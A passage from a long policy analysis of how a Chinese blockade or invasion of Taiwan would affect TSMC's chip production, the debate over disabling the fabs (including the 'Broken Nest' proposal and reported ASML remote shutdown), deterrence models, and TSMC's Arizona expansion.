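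During a blockade, China could allow its own trade with Taiwan and keep buying chips that it stopped others from buying. The CSIS study notes that the Union did something similar in the American Civil War, when it let cotton from the blockaded South through to northern mills that needed it. Taiwan could refuse to sell to China, but China supplies 37 percent of Taiwan's non-energy imports, and the study estimates that losing them would cut Taiwanese manufacturing by about a fifth.

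The results depended heavily on what the United States did. Without American forces, Chinese submarines and mines destroyed 40 percent of the ships heading for Taiwan. In a game where American and Taiwanese warships escorted convoys and China attacked them at sea, electricity production fell as low as 35 percent of normal but recovered fully by week 20. The defenders lost more than a hundred merchant ships, and each side lost hundreds of aircraft. The model cuts the supply to chip and electronics plants by 44 percent when electricity is at around 40 percent of normal, so even this successful defence would have interrupted chip production. Two of the five free-play games ended with American missiles hitting mainland China and Chinese missiles hitting Guam and Japan.

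### Missiles and an invasion

Attacking the power grid would stop the fabs much sooner than waiting for the fuel to run out. The CSIS model assumes that each ton of bombs removes 8.2 megawatts of generating capacity and that Taiwan can restore 1,738 megawatts, or 3 percent of the total, each week. China would have to drop

1,738 ÷ 8.2 ≈ 212 tons

a week just to cancel out the repairs. That is more than 400 missiles with half-ton warheads, although aircraft could also drop cheaper bombs. If Taiwan hardened the grid so that each ton did half the damage, and doubled its repair rate, China would need about 850 tons. These figures describe average capacity, however, and a fab can lose its wafers in a single outage.

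In an invasion the fabs would probably stop within days, even if no missile hit them. In a February report on possible futures for the Taiwan Strait, Bloomberg Economics (2026) expects an invasion to bring massive missile strikes, cyberattacks and cut undersea cables. Many military targets are close to industrial sites, and engineers may not want to work during a siege.

| Chinese action | Chip production | Chip exports |
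|---|---|---|
| Quarantine that delays some fuel | Continues if other suppliers can deliver | Continue by air |
| Naval blockade with air traffic open | Falls over weeks as fuel runs out, and nearly ends after about two months | Continue by air while chips last |
| Full air and sea blockade | Falls at least as fast, since materials and parts cannot arrive | Stop at once |
| Missile attacks on the grid | Stops within hours or days in the areas that lose power | Depend on whether airports stay open |
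| Invasion | Probably stops within days | Stop at once |

Idle fabs would need time to resume production after the fighting or the blockade ended, and Bloomberg Economics thinks restarting exports could take months. If engineers needed two months to restart the machines and the first new wafers took another three, a fab that had lost power would ship nothing new for five months. Customers could get finished chips from the warehouses sooner, but their own stocks would have run out within weeks of the start of the blockade.

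### Could China run captured fabs?

Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in 2022 that an invasion would leave the company's factories "non-operable". He said they depended on a real-time connection with Europe, Japan and the United States for materials, spare parts, software and diagnosis. McCallion (2022) made the same argument in *Semiconductors are not a reason to defend Taiwan*, written for Defense Priorities. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that Chinese chip companies already rely on foreign equipment, almost all of it from the United States and its close allies.

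McKinney replies that Chinese engineers would probably find a "good enough" solution eventually. They surprised many people by doing so with older deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines. He adds that telling Beijing the fabs need not be destroyed because it could never run them is almost an invitation to take them.

Much of this disagreement is about how long China would be willing to wait. Liu and McCallion are almost certainly right about the first weeks. The toolmakers would have withdrawn their staff, many of TSMC's engineers would have fled or refused to cooperate, and machines that had lost power would need careful restarting.

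After a year, China might have some older production lines running, if the buildings had survived and enough local engineers were willing to work. China makes many of the chemicals for older processes and has long experience with DUV machines. TSMC's original 7-nanometre process used no EUV machines, so captured equipment could also help SMIC make more 7-nanometre-class chips. The EUV lines would be far harder to run. Technicians could strip some machines for parts to keep others running, but no Chinese company can yet replace ASML's most specialised parts.

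Five years might be enough to prove McKinney partly right, because Chinese engineers would have had complete EUV machines to study, along with TSMC's process records if these had survived. But what counts as "good enough" depends on the size of the chip. If a captured fab had four times as many defects as the fab in the earlier yield example, 67 percent of its small phone processors would still work, but the share of working large AI dies would fall from 45 percent to 4 percent, or two or three from a wafer with room for about 65. Spare circuits would improve the result, and a government might accept the waste for military chips, but it could not supply large data centres this way.

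Even if China managed to restart the fabs, their technology would by then have fallen behind newer processes. In the earlier worked example, an even chance of capturing fabs worth 20 raised the value of an attack from −5 to +5. If the fabs instead took five years to restart and lost half their value every two years, they would be worth about 3.5, and the attack would be worth −3.2. Under McKinney's argument, China would therefore still have some motive to seize the fabs, but a much weaker one than if it could take over a working TSMC. Deliberately disabling the fabs could weaken that motive further.

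The supply problem could arise without fighting. Bloomberg Economics suggests that if Taiwan and China unified peacefully and China gained control of the chip industry, Washington might extend its export controls to the island. The fabs would be undamaged and fully staffed, so they would probably decline over years as parts wore out, giving China more time to find replacements.

### What would the world economy lose?

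The most detailed recent estimate, from the same Bloomberg report, is that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost $10.6 trillion in the first year, or 9.6 percent of world output. A year-long blockade without a war would cost 5.3 percent. Bloomberg's January 2024 estimate for a war, which The Columbian carried, was similar, at about $10 trillion.

| Fall in output in the first year | War | Blockade |
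|---|---|---|
| World | 9.6% | 5.3% |
| Taiwan | 40% | 12.5% |
| China | 11% | 8.9% |
| United States | 6.6% | 3.2% |

By these figures, a blockade would hurt China almost three times as much as the United States, relative to the size of their economies. That weighs against the view that Beijing could cut off its rival's chips with little harm to its own economy. But the calculation covers the whole economy, including new tariffs on Chinese exports, and the balance in AI computing power could be quite different.

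Bloomberg Economics assumes that in a blockade the world would lose 62 percent of its most advanced logic chips and 31 percent of less advanced ones, based on 2024 production capacity. It also assumes that factories using chips would cut their output roughly in proportion, by 60 percent for products such as smartphones and 30 percent for cars and home electronics. In the same scenario, the United States and China impose 50 percent tariffs on each other, and financial markets take a moderate shock.

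The report does not separate the cost of losing chips from the cost of the tariffs and the market shock, but its figures allow a rough estimate. Industries that use chips directly produce almost $6 trillion a year, or 5.3 percent of world output. If they lost 30 to 60 percent of that, the direct damage would be roughly $1.8 trillion to $3.5 trillion. The report's total estimate for the blockade is close to $6 trillion. The rest comes from the tariffs, the market shock and the indirect effects of the chip shortage, such as steelmakers selling less to carmakers.

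Taiwan's part is even harder to isolate in the war scenario. Bloomberg attributes 15.5 points of South Korea's 23 percent loss, or about two-thirds, to chips, 6 to trade and 1.5 to finance, according to The Asia Business Daily's *If War Breaks Out, Korea's Economy Could Shrink 23%*. But the model also assumes that China stops exporting its own chips, which removes another 32 percent of the world's capacity for older types. It also counts only the larger of the chip shock and the trade shock for each industry. Even if the fabs survived the war, many factories hit by the chip shock would still lose output because they could not ship their goods.

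Narrower studies give smaller numbers. The Stimson Center's *Would Anyone “Win” a Taiwan Conflict* cites an estimate by the research firm Rhodium Group that a year-long blockade would cost chip-using industries about $1.6 trillion. That is close to the lower end of the direct damage calculated above, although Rhodium counted lost sales, which exceed the value an industry adds. ITIF (2025), a Washington technology think tank, looked only at prices. It found that Taiwan makes 44.2 percent of the logic chips the United States imports, and that a major disruption would raise the price American producers pay by 59 percent. A price estimate works best for a partial shortage, since a company that needs one particular TSMC chip may be unable to buy it at any price.

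Bloomberg's assumption that output falls in line with chip supply could overstate or understate the loss. Companies would reduce the loss by sending scarce chips to their most valuable products, as carmakers did during the 2021 shortage. But a single missing chip can stop a whole production line. Bloomberg estimates that a war would cost more than 15 percent of world output if every industry that depends on chips shut down completely.

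The length of the crisis matters at least as much. Bloomberg uses a full year to make its scenarios comparable, but it thinks a war might last only a few months and a blockade would probably end much sooner than a year. However, its model may understate the financial damage, because share prices and investment now depend heavily on AI, and both could collapse if the fabs stopped.

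## Should the fabs be disabled if China attacks?

China would probably struggle for years to run captured fabs, but its leaders might expect less difficulty than TSMC's engineers do. Disabling the fabs would mean making them unusable, by destroying them or shutting down machines remotely. Supporters want Beijing to know before any war that it would capture nothing useful. Taiwan, the United States or ASML might disable the fabs, and Beijing has different reasons to believe or doubt that each would do it.

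### The "Broken Nest" plan

*Broken Nest* (McKinney and Harris, 2021) is the best-known proposal to disable the fabs. Its title comes from a Chinese proverb that no egg stays whole beneath a broken nest. It was the US Army War College's most downloaded paper that year, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Trump's undersecretary of defense for policy repeatedly said TSMC fabs should be destroyed if China invades Taiwan*.

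McKinney and Harris's argument begins with doubts about military deterrence. They think China could probably conquer Taiwan even if American forces intervened, because Chinese missiles and radar can now keep those forces at a distance. An anonymous Chinese analyst with naval connections told them that China aimed to complete an invasion in 14 hours and expected the United States and Japan to need 24 hours to respond, but this is one person's account of a very optimistic plan. In a CSIS study published in 2023, China failed in most of 24 simulated invasions, though both sides suffered heavy losses.

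McKinney and Harris also expect the military problem to get worse. If Washington sent more forces to the region, China would build up too, and it is closer to Taiwan and cares more about the outcome. American threats to bomb the Chinese mainland are hard to believe because carrying them out could start a nuclear war. So they recommend deterrence by punishment, through penalties that don't require the United States to fight.

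The central penalty is the loss of TSMC. Taiwan would threaten to destroy the company's facilities if China invaded, in what the article calls a "targeted scorched-earth strategy". Destroying them would leave China's high-tech industries short of chips during the war and for years afterwards. The article cites an estimate that China made only 6 percent of the chips it used in 2020.

McKinney and Harris explain China's growing assertiveness by the military balance and Taiwan's political drift away from the mainland. They want to make Taiwan less attractive to conquer, but they put more weight on the harm China would suffer from losing its main chip supplier. In the illustrative attack model, their proposal would mean a larger L (China's chip losses) as well as a smaller G (the value of captured fabs). Retellings often get this reasoning slightly wrong. For example, Tom's Hardware's *Trump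 nominee favors destroying TSMC fabs if China invades Taiwan* attributes to their article the view that Beijing would care much less about Taiwan without its chip industry.

Disabling the fabs would probably harm China less now than in 2021, because China has come to depend less on TSMC. McKinney and Harris partly addressed this by suggesting that Taiwan also publicise plans to strike chip plants on the mainland with missiles, and that the United States, South Korea and others prepare to cut off chip exports to China. Taiwan would then be threatening to attack Chinese cities as well as its own factories, which is a much larger step.

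Beijing has to believe the threat, so McKinney and Harris's article proposes a mechanism that would disable the fabs automatically once an invasion was confirmed. Taiwan's leaders would also announce in advance that they would never let the industry fall into an enemy's hands. The United States and its allies would offer refuge to Taiwan's chip engineers and plan with Taipei to evacuate them quickly. In an Army War College interview about the article, McKinney said that factories can be rebuilt in time, but that rebuilding them depends on skilled people.

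Advocates of disabling the fabs cite Sweden, which threatened during the Second World War to wreck its iron mines if Germany invaded. Germany needed the ore for its arms industry and left Sweden alone. But Sweden kept selling ore to Germany until late in the war, so Hitler could get it without fighting. Taiwan could not offer China similar access, because China can buy only the advanced chips that Washington clears for sale. The ore also did not keep the region peaceful, since Germany invaded Norway in 1940 partly to protect the winter shipping route for Swedish iron.

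The threat to disable TSMC's fabs is one part of a package that McKinney and Harris propose. Taiwan would also buy more sea mines, mobile rockets and anti-ship missiles, and would prepare its population for civil disobedience and guerrilla war. Washington would plan sanctions and might signal that an invasion would free Japan, South Korea and Australia to build nuclear weapons. McKinney and Harris write that none of these penalties would be enough by itself.

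### The promise that goes with the threat

The other half of the plan, which critics often leave out, is to make peace more tolerable for Beijing. McKinney and Harris say that deterrence depends on the "cost of restraint" as well as the consequences of attacking. The cost of restraint is what China loses by waiting, if it thinks Taiwan is moving further away each year.

Washington would therefore restate that Taiwan's status is undetermined and that it has no plans to support formal independence, while still opposing any use of force. It might also withdraw from some vulnerable bases in Japan, though only once the penalties for an invasion were in place. Taiwan would remain separate, and China could still hope for eventual unification.

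McKinney and Harris want to give China's leaders reasons to wait, similar to those Mao Zedong described to Henry Kissinger in 1975. If the United States handed Taiwan over at once, Mao said, "I would not want it, because it's not wantable." He thought the island had too many counter-revolutionaries.

This half of the plan has become harder to carry out. In *Deterrence Gap* (2024), the same two writers, McKinney and Harris, argue that the "One China" formulas that let all sides live with the dispute are eroding, and they list the end of the silicon shield among the reasons for growing danger. They put the chance of a major invasion within ten years near the top of a range from 51 to 80 percent. Only 10 percent of the specialists in a survey they cite thought an invasion likely in that period, so their estimate is far from the mainstream.

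The 2024 monograph also devotes more space to military deterrence. It recommends using several deterrents at once, with Taiwan as the "deterrer-in-chief". If the monograph is right that Beijing now has less to lose from a chip shortage, the threat to disable TSMC's fabs has become a weaker part of the plan it proposes.

### If the United States did the destroying

Elbridge Colby, who helped write the Pentagon's defence strategy during Donald Trump's first term, backed a harsher version. In May 2023 he wrote that it would be "insane to let TSMC fall into China's hands untouched", and that this was "not just a Taiwanese decision" because the company was too important to everyone else. In 2024 he wrote, "Disabling or destroying TSMC is table stakes if China is taking over Taiwan", meaning the least the United States should do.

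Colby also thought the threat would help prevent a war. According to Asia Business Daily's *'TSMC Chotohwa Strategy' Growing Geopolitical Risks Amid US-China Conflict*, he argued that if Taiwan refused to say it would destroy the fabs, China would see a lack of resolve and become more likely to invade. That is possible, but Taiwan can show resolve in other ways, such as spending more on defence, which Colby also demanded. A threat to wreck the country's largest company after a defeat could just as easily suggest that its leaders expect to lose.

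The Senate confirmed Colby as the Pentagon's head of policy in April 2025 by a 54–45 vote (Taipei Times). At his hearing, he said Taiwan's fall "would be a disaster for American interests". He also called the island "very important" but not an "existential" interest, a remark Brookings (2026) cites in arguing against risking war over Taiwan. Someone who holds both views might well prefer destroying the fabs to fighting a long war for the island.

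Colby does not seem to have repeated the threat in public since taking office. In March 2026 he defended a new National Defense Strategy, which he had helped write, before the Senate Armed Services Committee. Roque reports in *Pentagon policy head faces Senate questions over NDS* that the committee's chairman, Roger Wicker, complained that the strategy did not mention Taiwan. Colby may still hold his earlier view, since officials would be unlikely to announce a plan to bomb a partner's factories. But his posts from 2023 and 2024 are the opinions of a private citizen, not American policy.

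Robert O'Brien, a former national security adviser to Trump, compared destroying the fabs to Britain's attack on the French fleet in 1940, which kept the ships out of German hands. But the British killed nearly 1,300 sailors from a country that had been their ally weeks before, and the new French government broke off relations. 王 reported on a Taiwanese news site in August 2026 that O'Brien had since said three times that only China would destroy Taiwan and TSMC.

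American destruction of the fabs also conflicts with the plan that inspired it. McKinney and Harris write that their strategy depends on the United States doing nothing that China would interpret as an act of war. An American missile strike on Chinese troops at a captured fab would clearly be one. If the United States struck before the troops arrived, it would be bombing the Taiwanese, whom it had been helping to defend.

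Taiwan's government has rejected the idea. Chiu Kuo-cheng, then defence minister, strongly opposed any American-led effort to destroy TSMC in a war, the technology site Fudzilla reported. He objected to foreigners attacking Taiwanese property, which does not rule out a Taiwanese plan. No government in Taipei has announced such a plan, and it would have strong reasons not to announce one, including the reaction of TSMC's customers and shareholders.

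### The remote shutdown report

In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML and TSMC had a way to disable the most advanced chipmaking machines. The story, which the Bangkok Post ran as *Taiwanese chip giant has invasion defence ready*, relied on anonymous sources. Two of them said American officials had privately expressed concern about what would happen if China attacked. Two others said that when the Dutch government asked about the danger, ASML reassured officials that it could disable TSMC's machines remotely. The Netherlands had also simulated an invasion to assess the risks.

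According to these sources, ASML could force its EUV machines to shut down through the systems it uses to service and update them. They did not describe a similar capability for the older machines or the many other tools in a fab. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment. The White House National Security Council and the US defence and commerce departments did not respond.

When Mark Liu spoke to CNN about "non-operable" factories, he was explaining how much the fabs depend on foreign suppliers, which they could lose without anyone deliberately disabling the machines. Bloomberg presented his remark as a hint that the machines could be disabled, but neither company seems to have publicly confirmed that capability since.

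A dispute in June 2026 revealed a little more about how closely ASML watches its machines. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told ASML executives that Washington believed an EUV machine might be operating in China. ASML denied ever shipping one there and argued that a machine weighing about 180 tonnes and needing constant servicing could hardly be moved or run without its knowledge (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*).

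That makes it more plausible that ASML would notice if someone tried to run a captured machine, but it doesn't show that ASML could stop them. Lutnick's suspicion suggests that at least some American officials doubt how much control ASML has once a machine is in the wrong hands, though they have published no evidence. When a Dutch member of parliament asked about the affair, the trade minister replied that the cabinet does not publicly discuss its contacts with individual companies or other countries (Sjoerdsma (2026), in *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)*), so the Dutch government's silence on a shutdown is weak evidence either way.

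Shutting down the lithography machines, if possible, would stop China from using them but not from studying them. Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026), in *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China*, think that having a machine could speed up Chinese work on individual components and reveal some design choices. It would not supply the experience of making thousands of processes work together, or the suppliers and maintenance needed to run machines at scale. A shutdown would therefore remove most of what China could gain in the first few years but leave part of the longer-term benefit.

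Unlike demolition, a shutdown might also be reversible. If Taiwan held out, ASML's engineers could in principle bring the machines back into service, although the war might have damaged them in other ways. Taiwan and its customers would lose much less from a shutdown than from demolition.

### What would the world lose, and who would lose most?

Michèle Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official, objected in 2023 that destroying TSMC would cost the world economy about $2 trillion in the first year and halt manufacturing. Her figure is within the $1.8 trillion to $3.5 trillion range calculated earlier for the direct damage from a year's chip shortage.

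Supporters can reply that an invasion would do most of this damage anyway. The fabs would probably stop production within days, and TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, told the American television programme *60 Minutes* that a war would destroy the company along with everything else. On this view, disabling the fabs would add little to the losses in the first few months.

The reply is much weaker for the following years, especially if Taiwan survives. A fab that had lost power might ship new chips again after five months, while a demolished one would take years to rebuild. In the example used so far, China has a 50 percent chance of winning, so if Taiwan blew up the fabs as soon as the invasion began, half the time it would repel the invaders but have needlessly destroyed its main industry.

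Waiting until defeat was certain would avoid this waste, but Chinese troops might reach the fabs before anyone gave the order to disable them. A reversible shutdown is the least wasteful early response, if one is available.

A critique in *The National Interest*, an American foreign policy magazine, argues that disabling the fabs would hurt Taiwan more than anyone else. TSMC's revenue equals roughly a fifth of Taiwan's yearly economic output but only about 1 percent of China's. People living under occupation would still need jobs and something valuable to sell. McKinney and Harris accept that the harm would be great, but argue that a war between the United States and China, fought over and around Taiwan, would hurt Taiwanese people far more.

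That comparison favours their threat only if it replaces an American war with China. Under Colby's version, Taiwan could suffer both the war and the loss of its fabs, because American forces would fight China and then destroy the fabs if they were losing.

### Is the threat unnecessary?

David Sacks, an Asia specialist (not Trump's former AI adviser), argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* that the United States could make the fabs useless to China without physical force by forbidding American companies to supply parts and support. Chen Ming-tong, then head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau, made a similar point in 2022. He compared TSMC to a hen that would lay no golden eggs for China, because it needs components from all over the world.

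Whether Chinese engineers could eventually get around this is still disputed, and McKinney's worry that such assurances invite Beijing to try is reasonable. But Sacks's alternative is much more credible. Once China had conquered Taiwan, American leaders would have strong reasons to ban exports to the captured fabs. The ban would cost some sales, but it would not require missiles, and the United States already applies similar rules to Chinese chipmakers.

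Sacks also thinks chips have almost no influence on Beijing's decision whether to attack. He writes that if China attacks, it will already have accepted the economic consequences, so neither capturing TSMC nor losing it would matter much. He may be right about a leader determined to fight, but chips could affect the decision of a leader who was close to undecided, and few people outside Beijing could tell the two apart.

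His objection about trust is harder to answer. Chinese state media began writing about an American "plan for the destruction of Taiwan" in February 2023, and Foreign Minister Qin Gang used the phrase the following month. When Taiwan's president gave O'Brien an award after his remarks, China's foreign ministry said this showed her party was "selling Taiwan away". Colby's posts later prompted Beijing's line about TSMC as meat on a chopping block.

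In May 2023, supporters of Beijing spread a clip of Seth Moulton, an American congressman, describing the idea of blowing up TSMC. Moulton says the clip was edited, and according to the blog No Man Is an Island, he said in the same remarks that Taiwanese people were not fans of the idea. People who saw only the threat could easily conclude that the United States cared about Taiwan's factories but not its people.

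Beijing-linked writers have since tried to present China as TSMC's protector. In August 2026 a social media account called Hupan Kanju promised that after unification the company would keep its managerial independence, gain access to the mainland market and share its success with smaller Taiwanese firms. An anonymous account cannot bind the Chinese government, but people are more likely to take such promises seriously if the other side seems prepared to destroy the fabs.

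Supporters of disablement could avoid some of this by leaving the decision to Taiwan's elected government. A public Taiwanese plan would still be unpopular, but Beijing could not so easily describe it as an American plot. However, Taiwan's leaders might not carry it out.

### Working backwards from a defeat

To test a threat like this, suppose Chinese troops are winning and Taiwan's leaders must decide whether to destroy the fabs. Destroying them can no longer prevent the invasion, so the leaders have to compare what they would gain by depriving China of the fabs with what their people would lose.

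If Taiwan's leaders valued depriving China of the fabs at 10 and keeping them working for the population under occupation at 30, destroying them would leave Taiwan 20 worse off. Chinese occupiers might also punish anyone who gave or carried out the order. If Beijing knew all this before the war, it would treat a threat to destroy the fabs as a bluff. In a study of Taiwan's options written for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, Yadav and Reason also conclude that such a threat has limited credibility.

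The payoffs could be different. Leaders who had fled abroad would not have to live with the consequences, and they might depend on an American government that wanted the fabs gone. Some might also act out of anger or a sense of duty. If they valued depriving China of the fabs at 40 instead of 10, they would carry out the threat. Beijing could not be sure which kind of leaders it would face.

That uncertainty has some deterrent value. McKinney and Harris write that Chinese leaders must "absolutely believe" in the destruction, but this asks for more than the attack model requires. If d is the chance that someone disables the fabs before China can use them, an attack in the earlier example is worth

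50 − 45 − 10 + 0.5 × 20 × (1 − d) = 5 − 10d

In this example, China is deterred only if Beijing thinks the threat to disable the fabs is probably real, meaning that d is above 50 percent. If Beijing saw only a 30 percent chance of disablement, it would still attack, because its expected payoff would be +2.

### Taking the choice away

An automatic trigger is meant to solve the problem by leaving Taiwan's leaders no decision to make at the last moment. It only works if China knows about it beforehand and believes nobody can turn it off. But Taiwan's leaders would want to save the fabs if the invasion failed, so they would always have a reason to keep a secret way of stopping the trigger, and Beijing would have reason to suspect that they had one.

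The trigger also needs a definition of invasion. Chinese troops landing on a beach near Taipei would qualify, but missiles fired at military bases, a naval blockade or the seizure of a small outlying island might not. Collins and Erickson (2023), in *Silicon Hegemon*, ask whether China could take over Taiwan's chip industry without invading. If Taipei accepted unification under pressure, no troops would have landed, so a trigger based on a landing would not apply. A broader trigger would cover more of these cases, but the fabs might then be destroyed in a crisis that diplomats could have settled.

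An order from abroad to disable the fabs might never arrive, because China would probably cut Taiwan's undersea cables early in a war. Treating the loss of contact as proof of an invasion would solve this problem, but earthquakes and ships' anchors also break cables, so the fabs could be disabled by mistake. CNAS imagined an accident in its strategy game in which engineers could not tell a software failure from a cyberattack. Such an accident would be far more dangerous if it could trigger the destruction of the fabs.

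Suppose an automatic system had a 1 percent chance of going off by mistake each year. The chance of at least one false alarm in ten years would be

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

At Flournoy's $2 trillion figure, those mistakes would cost the world an average of $20 billion a year. Bloomberg Economics puts the cost of a war at $10.6 trillion in the first year, so the system would offset the cost of its false alarms if it lowered the yearly chance of war by about 0.2 percentage points. That is a surprisingly small reduction for the world as a whole, even though the calculation ignores losses after the first year. But Taiwan would bear a far larger share of the damage than other countries, and no elected government is likely to accept a one-in-ten chance of accidentally destroying its most valuable company.

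Requiring a person to confirm the alarm would prevent most mistakes, but it would also bring back the original doubt about whether anyone would go through with disabling the fabs. Evacuating the engineers raises a similar timing problem. Airports will probably close once an invasion begins, but flying out thousands of key staff beforehand would disrupt production, frighten the public and perhaps convince Beijing that Taiwan was preparing for war.

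China could also try to seize the fabs before Taiwan could disable them. The more Beijing knew about Taiwan's plan, the more reason it would have to make the science parks an early target, perhaps using agents already on the island. This would put TSMC's staff in more danger in the opening hours, but it would also divert some Chinese forces from other objectives, which would help the defenders slightly.

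Beijing might well find an American threat to destroy the fabs more believable than a Taiwanese one, because the United States would lose less by carrying it out. If China controlled Taiwan, the United States could no longer count on the fabs' chips, so destroying the fabs would cost it little economically and would deny them to a rival. But an American president would still have to attack Chinese-held territory after a defeat, when the fighting might otherwise be ending, and risk nuclear war.

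A remote shutdown by ASML or the Dutch government would not require firing on anyone. China might retaliate against ASML's remaining sales there or against Dutch trade in general, but the harm would be small compared with that of a war. A remote shutdown is therefore the most credible form of early disablement, provided the capability is real and still works when communications cables are cut.

### Would the United States have less to save?

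Disablement could also make the United States less likely to fight. If the fabs were certain to be destroyed when an invasion began, an American president could no longer save the chip supply by defending the island. In the attack model, that would lower q, the chance that the United States fights, and raise China's chance of winning. The table keeps the values used earlier.

| Assumptions | Chance the US fights | Calculation | Result |
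|---|---|---|---|
| Usable fabs worth 20, no disablement | 60% | 50 − 45 − 10 + 10 | +5, China attacks |
| Fabs certain to be disabled | 60% | 50 − 45 − 10 | −5, China is deterred |
| Fabs certain to be disabled, US slightly less willing | 50% | 55 − 45 − 10 | 0, China is indifferent |
| Fabs certain to be disabled, US much less willing | 40% | 60 − 45 − 10 | +5, China attacks |

The last row assumes that disabling the fabs would deny them to China without making it any less willing to attack. The row is pessimistic, because 40 percent is the chance that the United States would fight if chips played no part in the decision. An invasion would probably stop the fabs anyway, so even without demolition, a president would be fighting for the chance to restart them later, and for Japan, American alliances and Taiwan's people. Of these reasons, demolition would remove only the chance of an early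 restart.

But the gain from disablement may be overstated too. In the earlier case where China needed five years to restart the fabs, an attack was already worth −3.2 to China without any threat to destroy them. Certain destruction would lower that to −5, but the benefit would disappear if the chance of American intervention fell from 60 to about 56 percent. The case for taking this risk therefore weakens as one becomes more confident that China couldn't run the fabs.

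McKinney and Harris would accept a lower chance of American intervention because they want to rely less on the threat of a great-power war, though they leave some ambiguity about whether the United States would fight. If the chance of intervention fell to 20 percent, China would win 70 percent of the time, and an attack would be worth +15 to China with the fabs destroyed. Their other penalties (sanctions, guerrilla resistance and the prospect of nuclear-armed neighbours) would together have to lower that value by more than 15 to deter China.

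A shutdown that ASML could reverse should reduce American willingness to fight much less than demolition would, because the fabs would still be standing if the defence succeeded.

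## Does building fabs in the United States weaken Taiwan's protection?

The United States would lose less from a shutdown of Taiwan's fabs, deliberate or not, if it could get the same chips at home. TSMC is building a large group of fabs in Phoenix, Arizona, and many people in Taiwan fear that each new one gives Washington less reason to defend the island. Others think the investment ties the United States and Taiwan closer together, or that it is too small to matter. The effect depends largely on how many advanced chips Arizona can make, and how soon.

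### The Arizona fabs

TSMC's first Arizona fab has made chips in volume since late 2024 on N4, an improved version of the 5-nanometre process that TSMC introduced in Taiwan in 2020. The Arizona Commerce Authority's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* (2026) reports yields comparable to those in Taiwan, which settles an early doubt about whether TSMC's methods would work in America. Apple expects the fab to make more than 100 million chips for its products in 2026, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026).

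The second fab will use N3. In December 2022 TSMC scheduled production there for 2026, but later delayed it to 2028. In January 2026 it moved the date up to the second half of 2027 because American customers wanted chips sooner (Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026)). On its October call it narrowed this to the third quarter of 2027 (Chinese transcript in Wallstreetcn's *台积电法说会* (2026)).

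| Arizona fab | Process | Stage in December 2026 | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | N4 | Running | Since late 2024 |
| Second | N3 | Installing machines | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Third | N2 and A16, a later 2-nanometre-class process | Under construction | By the end of the decade |
| Fourth | N2 and A16 | Early construction | No firm date |
| Fifth | Not specified | Groundbreaking on 4 December | No firm date |

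TSMC took about three and a half years to go from starting construction to volume production at the first fab. At that pace, the fifth would start production in mid-2030. Electronics360's *TSMC to build 5 more Arizona fabs* (2026) reported in January that TSMC aimed to have its third to sixth fabs producing by 2030, which now looks optimistic for the sixth.

The official plan is for 12 factories and a research centre, and the Arizona agency counts the factories as ten wafer fabs and two packaging plants. That breakdown may be too precise, because C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, told analysts in July that the latest expansion meant "four or more" fabs and agreed that this number included packaging.

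### $265 billion or $365 billion?

TSMC has committed $265 billion to Arizona, according to its Arizona page. The commitment began at $12 billion in 2020, had grown to $65 billion by 2024, and rose by $100 billion in March 2025 and another $100 billion in July 2026.

The confusion began at the groundbreaking for the fifth fab, where Wei announced that TSMC was investing an additional $100 billion and President Donald Trump said this brought the total to $365 billion. TSMC then told Reuters that Wei had meant the $100 billion from July, and that its official investment "remains US$265 billion". A White House official nevertheless repeated the higher figure, according to Reuters' *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026). A White House press release also gave that figure the next day, and EconoTimes reported it in *Trump breaks ground on TSMC chipmaking expansion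 in Arizona* (2026). Deutscher (2026), in *TSMC to invest $100B more in US chip infrastructure*, also counted the $100 billion twice. The figure to use is $265 billion, because it comes from the company making the investment.

Even that sum will probably take until well into the 2030s to spend, although TSMC began spending in 2021. The company's worldwide budget for new plant and machinery in 2026 is $60 billion to $64 billion. If Arizona received 30 percent of the midpoint, $62 billion, every year, spending $265 billion would take about 14 years. At the $85 billion budget Goldman Sachs forecasts for 2027, it would take a little over ten. TSMC told analysts in July that it had a plan for the latest $100 billion but no firm schedule, because the pace would depend on the market and customers' demand.

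### How much of TSMC's output comes from Arizona?

TSMC doesn't publish Arizona's share of its output, but a rough estimate is possible. The company originally planned for its first fab there to make 20,000 wafers a month. If the fab now makes 20,000 to 30,000 and TSMC sells each for about $20,000, they would bring in $1.2 billion to $1.8 billion a quarter. TSMC took in somewhat under $37 billion from processes of 7 nanometres and finer in the third quarter of 2026, so Arizona's share of that revenue would be 3 to 5 percent.

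Apple's order suggests that an output in the low tens of thousands of wafers a month is plausible. A wafer has room for about 640 chips of one square centimetre, and at a 90 percent yield roughly 575 of them work. Making 100 million such chips in a year would take about 14,500 wafers a month. Many of Apple's chips are smaller, but the fab also supplies other customers, including the American processor company AMD. Arizona also accounts for a small share of TSMC's workforce, with more than 3,500 workers, a little under 4 percent of the total.

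TSMC does not use its newest processes, N3 and N2, in Arizona. Together, these processes brought in 41 percent of the company's wafer revenue in the third quarter.

The Arizona Commerce Authority expects Arizona to have around 30 percent of TSMC's capacity at 2 nanometres and below once the company has finished every fab it has announced, but gives no year. If all ten Arizona wafer fabs go ahead, eight will use those processes, so each would add slightly less than 4 percentage points. If one or two of the eight are in full production at the end of 2030, and Taiwan has by then built 70 percent of its eventual capacity, Arizona's share would be 7 to 13 percent. Its share of all capacity at 7 nanometres and below would probably also be about a tenth, because the N4 and N3 fabs would add to Arizona's total while many older lines would still be running in Taiwan.

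TSMC's second Japanese fab should start making N3 chips in 2028, which would reduce Taiwan's share of world capacity by roughly as much as one Arizona fab. The German fab will make older types of chip and won't affect the leading edge. Samsung's new fab in Texas and Intel's in Arizona could lower Taiwan's share further. Counting all three companies, BCG projected that the United States would have 28 percent of capacity below 10 nanometres by 2032, which would still leave most of that capacity abroad.

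### When can Arizona package its own chips?

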